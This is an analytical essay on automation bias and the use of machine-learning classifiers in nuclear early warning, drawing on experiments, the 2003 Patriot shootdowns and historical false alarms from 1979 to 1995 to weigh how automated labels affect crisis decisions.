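An analyst with a long queue can put little effort into checking each machine label. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, add that a machine's suggestion is easy to see, while the evidence against it may take work to find. Under time pressure, people tend to judge by the information that is easiest to see.

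A classifier's good record makes checking its labels seem less worthwhile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Checking less is partly sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier mislabels one alarm in 1,000 and a proper check takes five minutes. An analyst would spend about 83 hours checking for each error she found. If she skips a check, the label will almost always be right anyway, so she will learn that skipping checks is safe.

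An analyst may also lose the skill that makes her checks useful. Aviation Today argues that pilots who sometimes fly by hand probably monitor the automation better the rest of the time. This is plausible, though the article offers no measurements. If missile-warning software removed 80% of false tracks, the crew would get 80% less practice at recognising them, and they would need that practice most when the software failed.

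People also try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, and sharing it with a computer can have the same effect. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more of its wrong instructions. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But performance did not change significantly when the experimenters tried to make pilots accountable, so pilots who feel responsible may just be more careful people.

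The risk of blame can also give analysts a reason to accept labels they doubt. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the software and is wrong is likely to be blamed personally, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the machine.

Managers can make automation bias worse by rewarding speed. Amoroso and colleagues describe reports by two magazines, +972 and Local Call, about software that Israel's military allegedly used to propose bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source told the magazines that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to check that it was male. Another said that superiors judged the team by how many targets it produced. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and say that the use of the software reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.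 If so, the cause was the threshold commanders set, which training reviewers to resist automation bias would not have changed.

### Distrust after false alarms

Analysts can also learn from experience to ignore a system. At the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false alarms for every real event, an officer who had seen 1,000 alarms would have a 43% chance of never having seen a real one. Security analysts may likewise learn to ignore alerts after long runs of harmless ones.

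Some of this distrust is justified, because most of the alarms are false. But an analyst makes a mistake by applying the system's overall record to an alarm from a more reliable rule. Suppose one detection rule raises 990 false alarms a week, while another raises ten alarms, of which five are real. Only 0.5% of the system's alarms are real, and an analyst who judges the system as a whole may dismiss the second rule's alarms too.

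People can also reject a correct label because they have already made up their minds. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report that workshop participants in a simulated nuclear crisis tended to trust AI when it supported their existing views and dismiss it when it didn't. The participants included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, but an observation from a group exercise is fairly weak evidence. If officers behaved this way, a label could only make them more certain of what they already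 thought.

### The aircraft-identification experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a much larger experiment on a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds.

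Participants gave an answer and then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answers, and did so 23% of the time.

How often participants changed an answer after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI, measured by a scale that combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% at the bottom of this scale, peaked at 25% in the middle, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

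The top end of this curve is uncertain because the sample had few real experts. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also does not necessarily show automation bias, because half of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5, so it is hard to call them biased for taking advice.

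Describing the AI as extensively tested had little effect, raising the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points. Harder rounds raised it by 3.5 points. This "confidence" described the AI in general, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a confidence score of 0.95 for a particular aircraft.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for military staff, because fairly junior personnel do this kind of work and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. A later study gives reason to doubt this.

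### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the civilians 52%.

The cadets were also less likely to follow the AI when it gave wrong advice in the easier rounds. Their estimated chance of doing so was 8.3%, compared with 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference for civilians.

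Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Selection for West Point may also matter as much as anything taught there.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include cases in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and gave no reason to change it. The paper says that the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials with advice, and the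 analysis includes 516.

Neither experiment tested errors of omission, because participants had no chance to act on something the AI had failed to mention. Errors of omission could be the worse kind for a missile-warning crew. The cadets resemble such a crew more than the public does, but they had no operational experience, and no lives depended on their answers.

### Whether people and AI do better together

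*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

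The table gives more detail on how the combination compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. A positive number means the combination beat both.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

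In one set of experiments, an AI spotting fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. Another AI, identifying birds, was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

If this holds for missile warning, an officer who can overrule a very good launch detector may make its labels less accurate on average. She could still be worth having, because these experiments measure average performance, and a warning centre might accept many small mistakes to catch one false report of a nuclear attack.

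Showing people the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well they and the AI performed together. A confidence score can help an analyst decide when to trust a label only if the score is well calibrated and she knows how to use it. Many of the experiments may have lacked one or both of these conditions.

Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, they fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. AI agents carried out the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage,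 so some of the numbers may be wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's software tracks objects by radar and classifies them as aircraft or types of missile. It also sends a radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

On 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a track labelled as a missile approaching them and received no signal identifying it as friendly. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary. They fired, killing both men on board the Tornado. On 2 April, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

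The British investigators blamed equipment and training as well as the Patriot crew. They found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. They also criticised training that had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, with too little attention to spotting false alarms. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because of an established habit of relying on the automated settings.

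Both pieces of the crew's evidence were weaker than they looked. Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles in that airspace, so even a small rate of misclassification could produce more false missile labels than correct ones. The lack of a reply was also weak evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not reply either.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses air-defence incidents as one of its case studies. The Tornado case fits the definition of an error of commission, but it is less clear that the crew behaved unreasonably. If the label had been right, the crew were the target, and waiting might have killed them. Two disasters also don't show how often Patriot crews accept wrong labels, because nobody investigates the cases where a crew correctly held its fire.

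### Why a second opinion may add little

Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch a classifier's errors. But a reviewer who sees the label before forming her own view is not an independent check.

Suppose a reviewer working alone judges 90% of events correctly, whether or not they are attacks, and her mistakes are independent of the classifier's. She would catch 90 of every 100 wrong labels. Now suppose she sees each label first, with a score of 0.99 beside it, and properly checks only one in five, accepting the rest. She would catch only 18 of the 100, although her skill has not changed.

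Her agreement also becomes much weaker evidence. The last column of the table is for an event that the classifier has labelled an attack, with a 10% probability of being one before she reviews it. All the numbers are invented.

| How the reviewer works | Wrong labels caught, out of 100 | Likelihood ratio of her agreement | Probability of an attack if she agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every event before seeing the label | 90 | 9 | 50% |
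| Sees the label first and checks half | 45 | 1.7 | 16% |
| Sees the label first and checks one in five | 18 | 1.2 | 12% |

In the last row, the analyst would agree with the label for 98% of real attacks and 82% of harmless events. A commander who hears that "the software and the duty officer both call it an attack" may think he has two independent opinions, even though the officer's agreement adds little to the software's label.

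The real figures could be worse. The example assumes that her checks are as good as ever, but a label may also influence how she reads ambiguous evidence. The events that confuse a classifier may be hard for people too. If she checks only the labels with low scores, she will miss errors with high scores, which neural networks sometimes make on unfamiliar inputs.

The experiments offer some indirect support for keeping the label hidden at first. Horowitz and Kahn's participants, and later the cadets, committed to an answer before they received any advice. The cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the matched civilians 18%. In Skitka's experiment, the instructions came first, and students followed 65% of the wrong ones. The tasks and participants were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is large enough to justify testing a delayed label with warning crews.

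Adding another person does not necessarily help either. Skitka ran a second experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Both members of each pair had to monitor the same aid, although one also had arithmetic problems to do. Participants missed 31% of the unflagged events on average, and having a partner made no significant difference. If two people had each missed 31% independently, both would have missed only about 10% of those events. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce errors. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they still missed unflagged events.

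## How past false warnings of nuclear attack were resolved

Officers have several times had to judge warnings of nuclear attack that turned out to be false. The US government has declassified many documents on the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, but public accounts of the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995 rest mostly on interviews and press reports.

### What each warning conference could set in motion

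Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report describes three levels at which American command posts conferred. The counts below cover January 1979 through June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | What it could set in motion | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at four command posts | A judgement by NORAD's commander on whether North America was under threat | 3,850 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Early steps to help forces survive, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off | 4 |
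| Missile attack | The president and his most senior advisers | A decision on whether to retaliate | 0 |

A threat assessment conference would immediately escalate to a missile attack conference if NORAD's assessment was "medium" or "high", according to a White House notification list from February 1977. The list is held by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified US documents.

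NORAD also seems to have reported two kinds of certainty separately. Memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) record that NORAD officers reported a "system confidence" alongside their own assessment. The first presumably described whether the equipment was working properly, and the second whether there was an attack. A classifier that produced only one score would combine the two.

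Even a middle-level alert left little time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, about a missile that a submarine had apparently launched off Oregon. He later wrote that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). A radar had actually detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

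### Exercise data, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, displays at NORAD and other command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, and because it imitated an attack, the operators could not tell at once that it was false. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) adds that earlier false warnings had not resembled an all-out attack in this way.

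The best evidence against the alarm came directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon had noticed that the warning satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed over 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected none. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment.

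By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) and the Union of Concerned Scientists also describe missile and bomber crews going on alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had a reason to sound reassuring, but his account is probably more reliable because he wrote it in a top-secret memo within two weeks of the event.

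The most famous part of the story is the least certain. In a 1996 memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates repeated an account he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. In that account, an aide woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, and later 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. But Scott Sagan, who wrote a standard history of nuclear accidents, puts the November alarm at 8:50 in the morning, so the call may belong to a different false alarm.

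Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the apparent attack came from software being used to test NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier requested a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

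Brown also assured Carter that the error could not happen again because a new rule barred connecting the test computer without advance warning. Test data was mistaken for real data twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980, the computer of a radar still under test treated a simulated target as a real one. The next day, a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position during an exercise. Crews recognised both errors quickly, and no forces reacted. On 6 March, it helped that everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the exercise.

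A modern classifier would probably have labelled the November data an attack, and with a high score, because the scenario's authors had designed it to look like one. If simulated and real attacks look identical, no amount of training can separate them, and the odds depend only on how often each occurs:

**odds that the attack is real = yearly chance of a real attack ÷ yearly number of times test data leak into the live system**

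If leaks happen once a year and the yearly chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, the odds that an alarm comes from an attack rather than a leak are 1 to 1,000, however confident the classifier is. Software that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data would have helped, but instead of machine learning it could use a simple rule that flagged a display showing 200 missiles when working radars had detected none.

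### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft anyway. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

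All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not build up in the way that a real attack would.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The fault was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD checked its lines by continuously sending the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could see no sign of an attack while their equipment was sending SAC warnings of one.

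The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat and so end the incident. But a conference at that level required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The command post took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that officials dealt with the alarm without a threat assessment conference, although the GAO counts one. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

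NORAD stopped using the warning format for line checks, installed a display of its outgoing messages, and added programs to compare each message with the data used to create it. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, a number that the sender calculates from a message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result shows that the message changed in transit.

A better missile classifier at NORAD would have made no difference, because the sensor data were correct and the chip corrupted the messages afterwards. A classifier at SAC might have detected the unusual numbers, but the error checks are cheaper and much easier to test.

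Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, and considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution. Sagan, however, argues that officers might have been more nervous, and launched bombers or worse, if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, according to the National Security Archive's summary. The senators also warned that crews busy looking for the source of bad data might have mishandled a real attack that followed it.

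### Sunlight on clouds, 26 September 1983

The Soviet alarm came at a tense time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, when the system reported five American missile launches. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a siren and a large red screen that flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov said the system gave the warning its "highest" confidence rating. He put the odds that it was real at 50/50 and reported a malfunction to his superiors.

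He gave several reasons in interviews over the years:

- He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five.
- The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it.
- Operators watching other data had not confirmed the launches.
- He had "a funny feeling in my gut".

Stanislav Petrov said he decided within minutes that the alarm was false, then had to wait perhaps a quarter of an hour to find out whether he was right. Ground radars could not have detected missiles so early in their flight, so the lack of radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds in a satellite's line of sight. Engineers reportedly changed the system to check such detections against a satellite in a different orbit.

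The small number of missiles may have been stronger evidence of a false alarm than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The likelihood ratio is then 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 1 to 50. If Petrov had otherwise taken the "highest" rating to mean a 98% chance of attack, or odds of about 50 to 1, the small number of missiles would have lowered his estimate to about 50%.

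If the odds of a real attack are 50/50, the expected-cost rule favours reporting the alarm as false only if wrongly reporting an attack is worse than wrongly dismissing one. Petrov could reasonably have thought it was, because radar operators could soon have corrected a mistaken dismissal, whereas a mistaken report of an attack could have started preparations that were hard to stop.

Historians disagree about how close the Petrov incident came to a launch. Petrov had no authority to fire anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors, the general staff and the political leadership would all still have had to make decisions. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders were unlikely to launch on satellite data alone. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar claim in 2006, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. Most of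 the details come from Petrov himself, who gave them many years later. He deserves credit for good judgement under great pressure, but nobody can show that a different report would have started a war.

This is the case in which a modern classifier would be most likely to help. Software can predict the positions of the Sun, the satellite and the clouds well enough to work out when a reflection could look like a launch, and a classifier trained on earlier reflections might recognise a new one. But Oko had been in service for only about a year, so its archive may have held few examples of that alignment. Oko's software had already checked the detections and given them its top rating, and a neural network trained on the same short record could have made the same mistake with high confidence.

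It would also have been hard to build Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles into software. There is no data on how many missiles a superpower fires first in a nuclear war, so the developers would have had to assume a number.

### The Norwegian research rocket, 25 January 1995

More than eleven years later, scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected it, and its path reportedly resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Russian officers could take no comfort in seeing only one apparent missile, because an attack could have started with a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which might have blinded Russia's radars before the main strike.

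The public record doesn't include a rating for this warning like the "highest" one in Petrov's case. The warning went far enough up the chain of command that officers activated the briefcase linking President Boris Yeltsin to his nuclear commanders. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it for the first time. By most accounts, officers tracking the rocket concluded within about ten minutes that it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Svalbard.

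Russia had plenty of evidence against an attack. Its relations with the United States were fairly good, no other missiles had appeared, and Norway had notified it of the launch weeks before. But the notice had not reached the radar crew. Russia and Norway later improved how they passed on such notices.

Some analysts doubt that the danger was serious. Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to look in command. Activating the briefcase was also a step towards consultation, not an order to fire. The Russian records that might settle the question are not public.

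A score of 0.99 for "missile launch" would have been correct but not very helpful, because the officers needed to know where the rocket was going and why. The Soviet training launches of March 1980 had posed the same problem. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Software that matched radar tracks with launch notices would have helped only if someone had entered the notice in its database. An official who failed to forward a letter to the radar crew might have failed to do that too.

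### Why four good outcomes are not a success rate

After the alarms of June 1980, Brown told Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information, according to Time. People had judged the warnings correctly, but that record may not show that human judgement is reliable.

Four successes would be weak evidence even in a random sample, because people who judged correctly only 47% of the time would still get four out of four about once in 20 tries. These cases also suffer from selection bias, because the ones historians can study are mostly those that ended well. If officers had wrongly confirmed an attack and their leaders had retaliated, there might be no surviving archive to record it.

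In an extreme hypothetical case, 100 countries each face four false warnings, and one wrong judgement destroys a country and its records. About 66 countries would survive if their officers judged correctly 90% of the time, and about six if the officers did no better than a coin toss. Historians in every surviving country would find the same perfect record, so they could not tell from it how reliable their officers had been.

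The record does include human failures in settings where mistakes are survivable. The crew of the USS Vincennes and the Patriot crews of 2003 misjudged what they were seeing, and investigators could document the errors afterward. These cases don't give an error rate for nuclear warning either, because the conditions were different, but they are a reason to doubt that the perfect nuclear record reflects perfect judgement.

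The four cases also include no real attacks, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the evidence would have been right all four times. The record therefore doesn't show whether the officers used good judgement or habitually disbelieved warnings, or whether they would have recognised a real attack in time.

No one knows how many false warnings there have been. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of false data caused by equipment faults before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year. A false alert on 28 May 1980 did not become public for more than thirty years. GAO auditors testified in the mid-1980s that false events were still occurring (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). Many of these were probably trivial, but a success rate can't be calculated without a count of every serious case, including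 any that governments still keep secret.

Four famous near misses show how warning systems can fail, though not how common each kind of failure is. In 1979 the data were simulated, in 1980 a chip altered the messages after the analysis, and in 1995 a notice didn't reach its intended recipients. The system mistook a natural event for missiles only in 1983. Developers train classifiers to avoid that kind of error, so a test of the classifier alone would miss at least three other ways in which a false warning can reach a commander.

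## How an automated label affects a crisis decision

The missile's flight time limits how long anyone can spend judging a warning. It is about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and might be 15 for one fired from a submarine fairly near the coast. The staff also need the last few minutes to send an order.

### The time budget

The figures below are assumptions, because no government publishes a current timetable for these steps. They are broadly consistent with public accounts and apply to a country that wants to launch its land-based missiles before incoming ones can destroy them.

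| Step | Intercontinental missile (minutes) | Submarine-launched missile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a satellite picks up the burning motor | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment: crews check the track and wait for radar | 9 | 4 |
| Conference: officers confer, then reach and brief the leader | 3 | 3 |
| Decision: whatever time is left | 12 | 2 |
| Transmission: staff send the order, and crews authenticate it and launch | 5 | 5 |
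| Total flight | 30 | 15 |

The steps can overlap, because officers can start telephoning before the radar report comes in. Even so, the submarine-launched missile leaves almost no time to decide, and one that arrived in ten minutes would leave none. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen, a figure between those in the two columns.

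Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme for military AI, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders could have "mere minutes" to make a nuclear decision in a case such as launch on warning, but days or weeks in others.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching nuclear forces after detecting an attack but before it lands. A country that plans to do this has to decide from sensor data and any attached labels. A country that can wait for impact will have far better evidence, because nuclear detonations would show that the warning wasn't just a software fault.

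Launching does not stop missiles already in flight, so waiting adds only the loss from retaliating later or being unable to retaliate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching on a false alarm would cause a loss of 100 units. A country that keeps all its missiles in silos might put the loss from waiting through a real attack at 50, and it would minimize its expected loss by launching if the probability of an attack was above 67%. A country with submarines safely at sea might put the loss from waiting at 1, which raises the threshold to 99%. A classifier that moved the leader's estimate from 60% to 80% would reverse the decision in the first country and make no difference in the second.

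The United States has missiles in both silos and submarines, and according to its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it could launch while under attack but did not rely on doing so. Russia's published policy permits launch on warning but does not require it. The policy lists reliable data about a ballistic-missile launch against Russian territory among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union also prepared for the possibility that its leaders would not survive to give an order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", in *Out of the Loop*. Once somebody switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had no link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. Such a system removes some of the pressure to act on a warning label, because leaders who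 expect retaliation to happen without them have less need to launch early.

China has long said it would never use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. The Pentagon believes China is now preparing some of its forces to launch on warning. If so, Chinese experts' hope that AI can tell real alarms from false ones matters more than it would have twenty years ago. But these are declared policies and outside assessments, and nobody knows what a leader in any of the three countries would do.

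It is also unclear how far AI has entered these systems. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues thought all three countries would probably explore nuclear uses of AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had described in testimony opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (quoted in Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, though Shanahan may have meant something narrower by "directly".

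### What happens to a label on its way up

A label can give leaders more time, though less than its promoters might hope. The Defense Innovation Unit aims to save three seconds by cutting the processing delay from five seconds to two. Crews spend most of the assessment time shown in the table waiting for the missile to rise above a radar's horizon, and a classifier can't shorten that wait.

A label can save several minutes only if officers trust it enough to brief the leader before the radar reports. For the intercontinental missile, this might move the briefing up by eight minutes, giving the leader 20 minutes instead of 12. But she would start with much weaker evidence. Under the illustrative odds used earlier for dual phenomenology, the chance of attack would be about 2% before the radar report and about 95% after it. The early briefing is still useful if she waits for the radar before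 acting.

The label also affects who has to justify their view. Under the American procedures of 1977, NORAD's rating could bring the president into the conference. If software proposes that rating, an officer who agrees can stay silent, but one who disagrees has to explain why, perhaps in thirty seconds, on a call with her superiors. She has the same burden if the software proposes "false track" and she suspects a real missile. If the classifier abstained and labeled the alarm "unresolved", both sides would have to make their case, but this would help little if it rarely abstained.

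Uncertainty can also disappear as people summarise. Suppose a track has a 95% chance of being a missile. If it is a missile, there is an 80% chance that it is heading for North America, and if it is heading there, a 60% chance that the launch is hostile. A crew that reported only the most likely answer to each question would tell the conference that a hostile missile was on its way to North America, but the chance that all three answers are right is only 46%. Passing the classifier's score up the chain would not solve this if the score was the 0.95, which is only the probability that the track is a missile. A leader with two minutes to decide could easily mistake it for the probability of an attack.

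Finally, a label can cause military movements that the other side detects. Suppose that American bombers take off because of a false alarm, and that such a mass take-off is 100 times more likely before a real American attack than at other times. A Russian analyst who had put the odds of an attack at 1 to 10,000 should now put them at 1 to 100. If Russia then disperses its mobile missiles, American satellites will detect that, and the original false alarm will seem more credible. This can happen without a second classifier error, because the bombers and missiles really are moving. Each side would be treating the other's reaction as fresh evidence, although both reactions resulted from the same wrong label.

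Whether the two sides' reactions settle down depends on how strongly each responds to the other. If each response is half as large as the one before, the responses add up to twice the first. If each is nine-tenths as large, they add up to ten times the first. If each is at least as large as the one before, they never settle. There is no public evidence that the brief American alerts of 1979 and 1980 set off such a spiral, but in a crisis each side would be watching more closely and have more forces ready to move.

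Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state takes an escalatory action it didn't intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately but doesn't realise it is crossing an opponent's red line. Sending up bombers as a precaution could be inadvertent escalation even if every officer followed the rules.

### The case that better classification makes crises safer

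The argument for better classification has four premises:

1. Crews with classifiers would dismiss more false alarms, and identify real launches sooner, than crews without them.
2. Leaders would therefore have better information and more time.
3. They would use the time to check the warning and consider their options.
4. Leaders who trust their warning system have less reason to strike first for fear of a surprise attack.

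Horowitz and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and think it could give leaders more time in a crisis. But they think its effect depends on where in the nuclear system a country uses it, and on how well the country designs the software and trains the operators. In 2019 they judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control.

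Machine-learning triage could plausibly improve the narrow task of telling missiles from fires and reflections, although the only published figures come from interested parties. It also saves time, but the radar's horizon limits how much.

A leader who doubts that she would see an attack coming may feel she has to act on the first hint of one. A good warning system removes that worry, most reliably for a country whose forces could survive an attack. A country that expects to lose its missiles on the ground might instead respond to better warning by adopting launch on warning, because the label is now good enough to make that seem feasible. The classifier could then reduce the number of false alarms but make each remaining one more dangerous.

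### The case that it makes them more dangerous

Critics can accept that classifiers will reduce false alarms and still expect more risk. The expected number of mistaken launches is:

**false alarms that reach leaders × chance that leaders launch on one**

If software cut the number of false alarms by 80% but leaders became ten times as likely to launch in response to each one that remained, the risk of a mistaken launch would double. A fivefold increase would leave the risk unchanged. Some extra trust would be justified, because the alarms that passed the filter would be more likely to be real, but most of them could still be false. Nobody has measured how leaders' trust would change. It might hardly change, particularly if they had seen the system fail in exercises.

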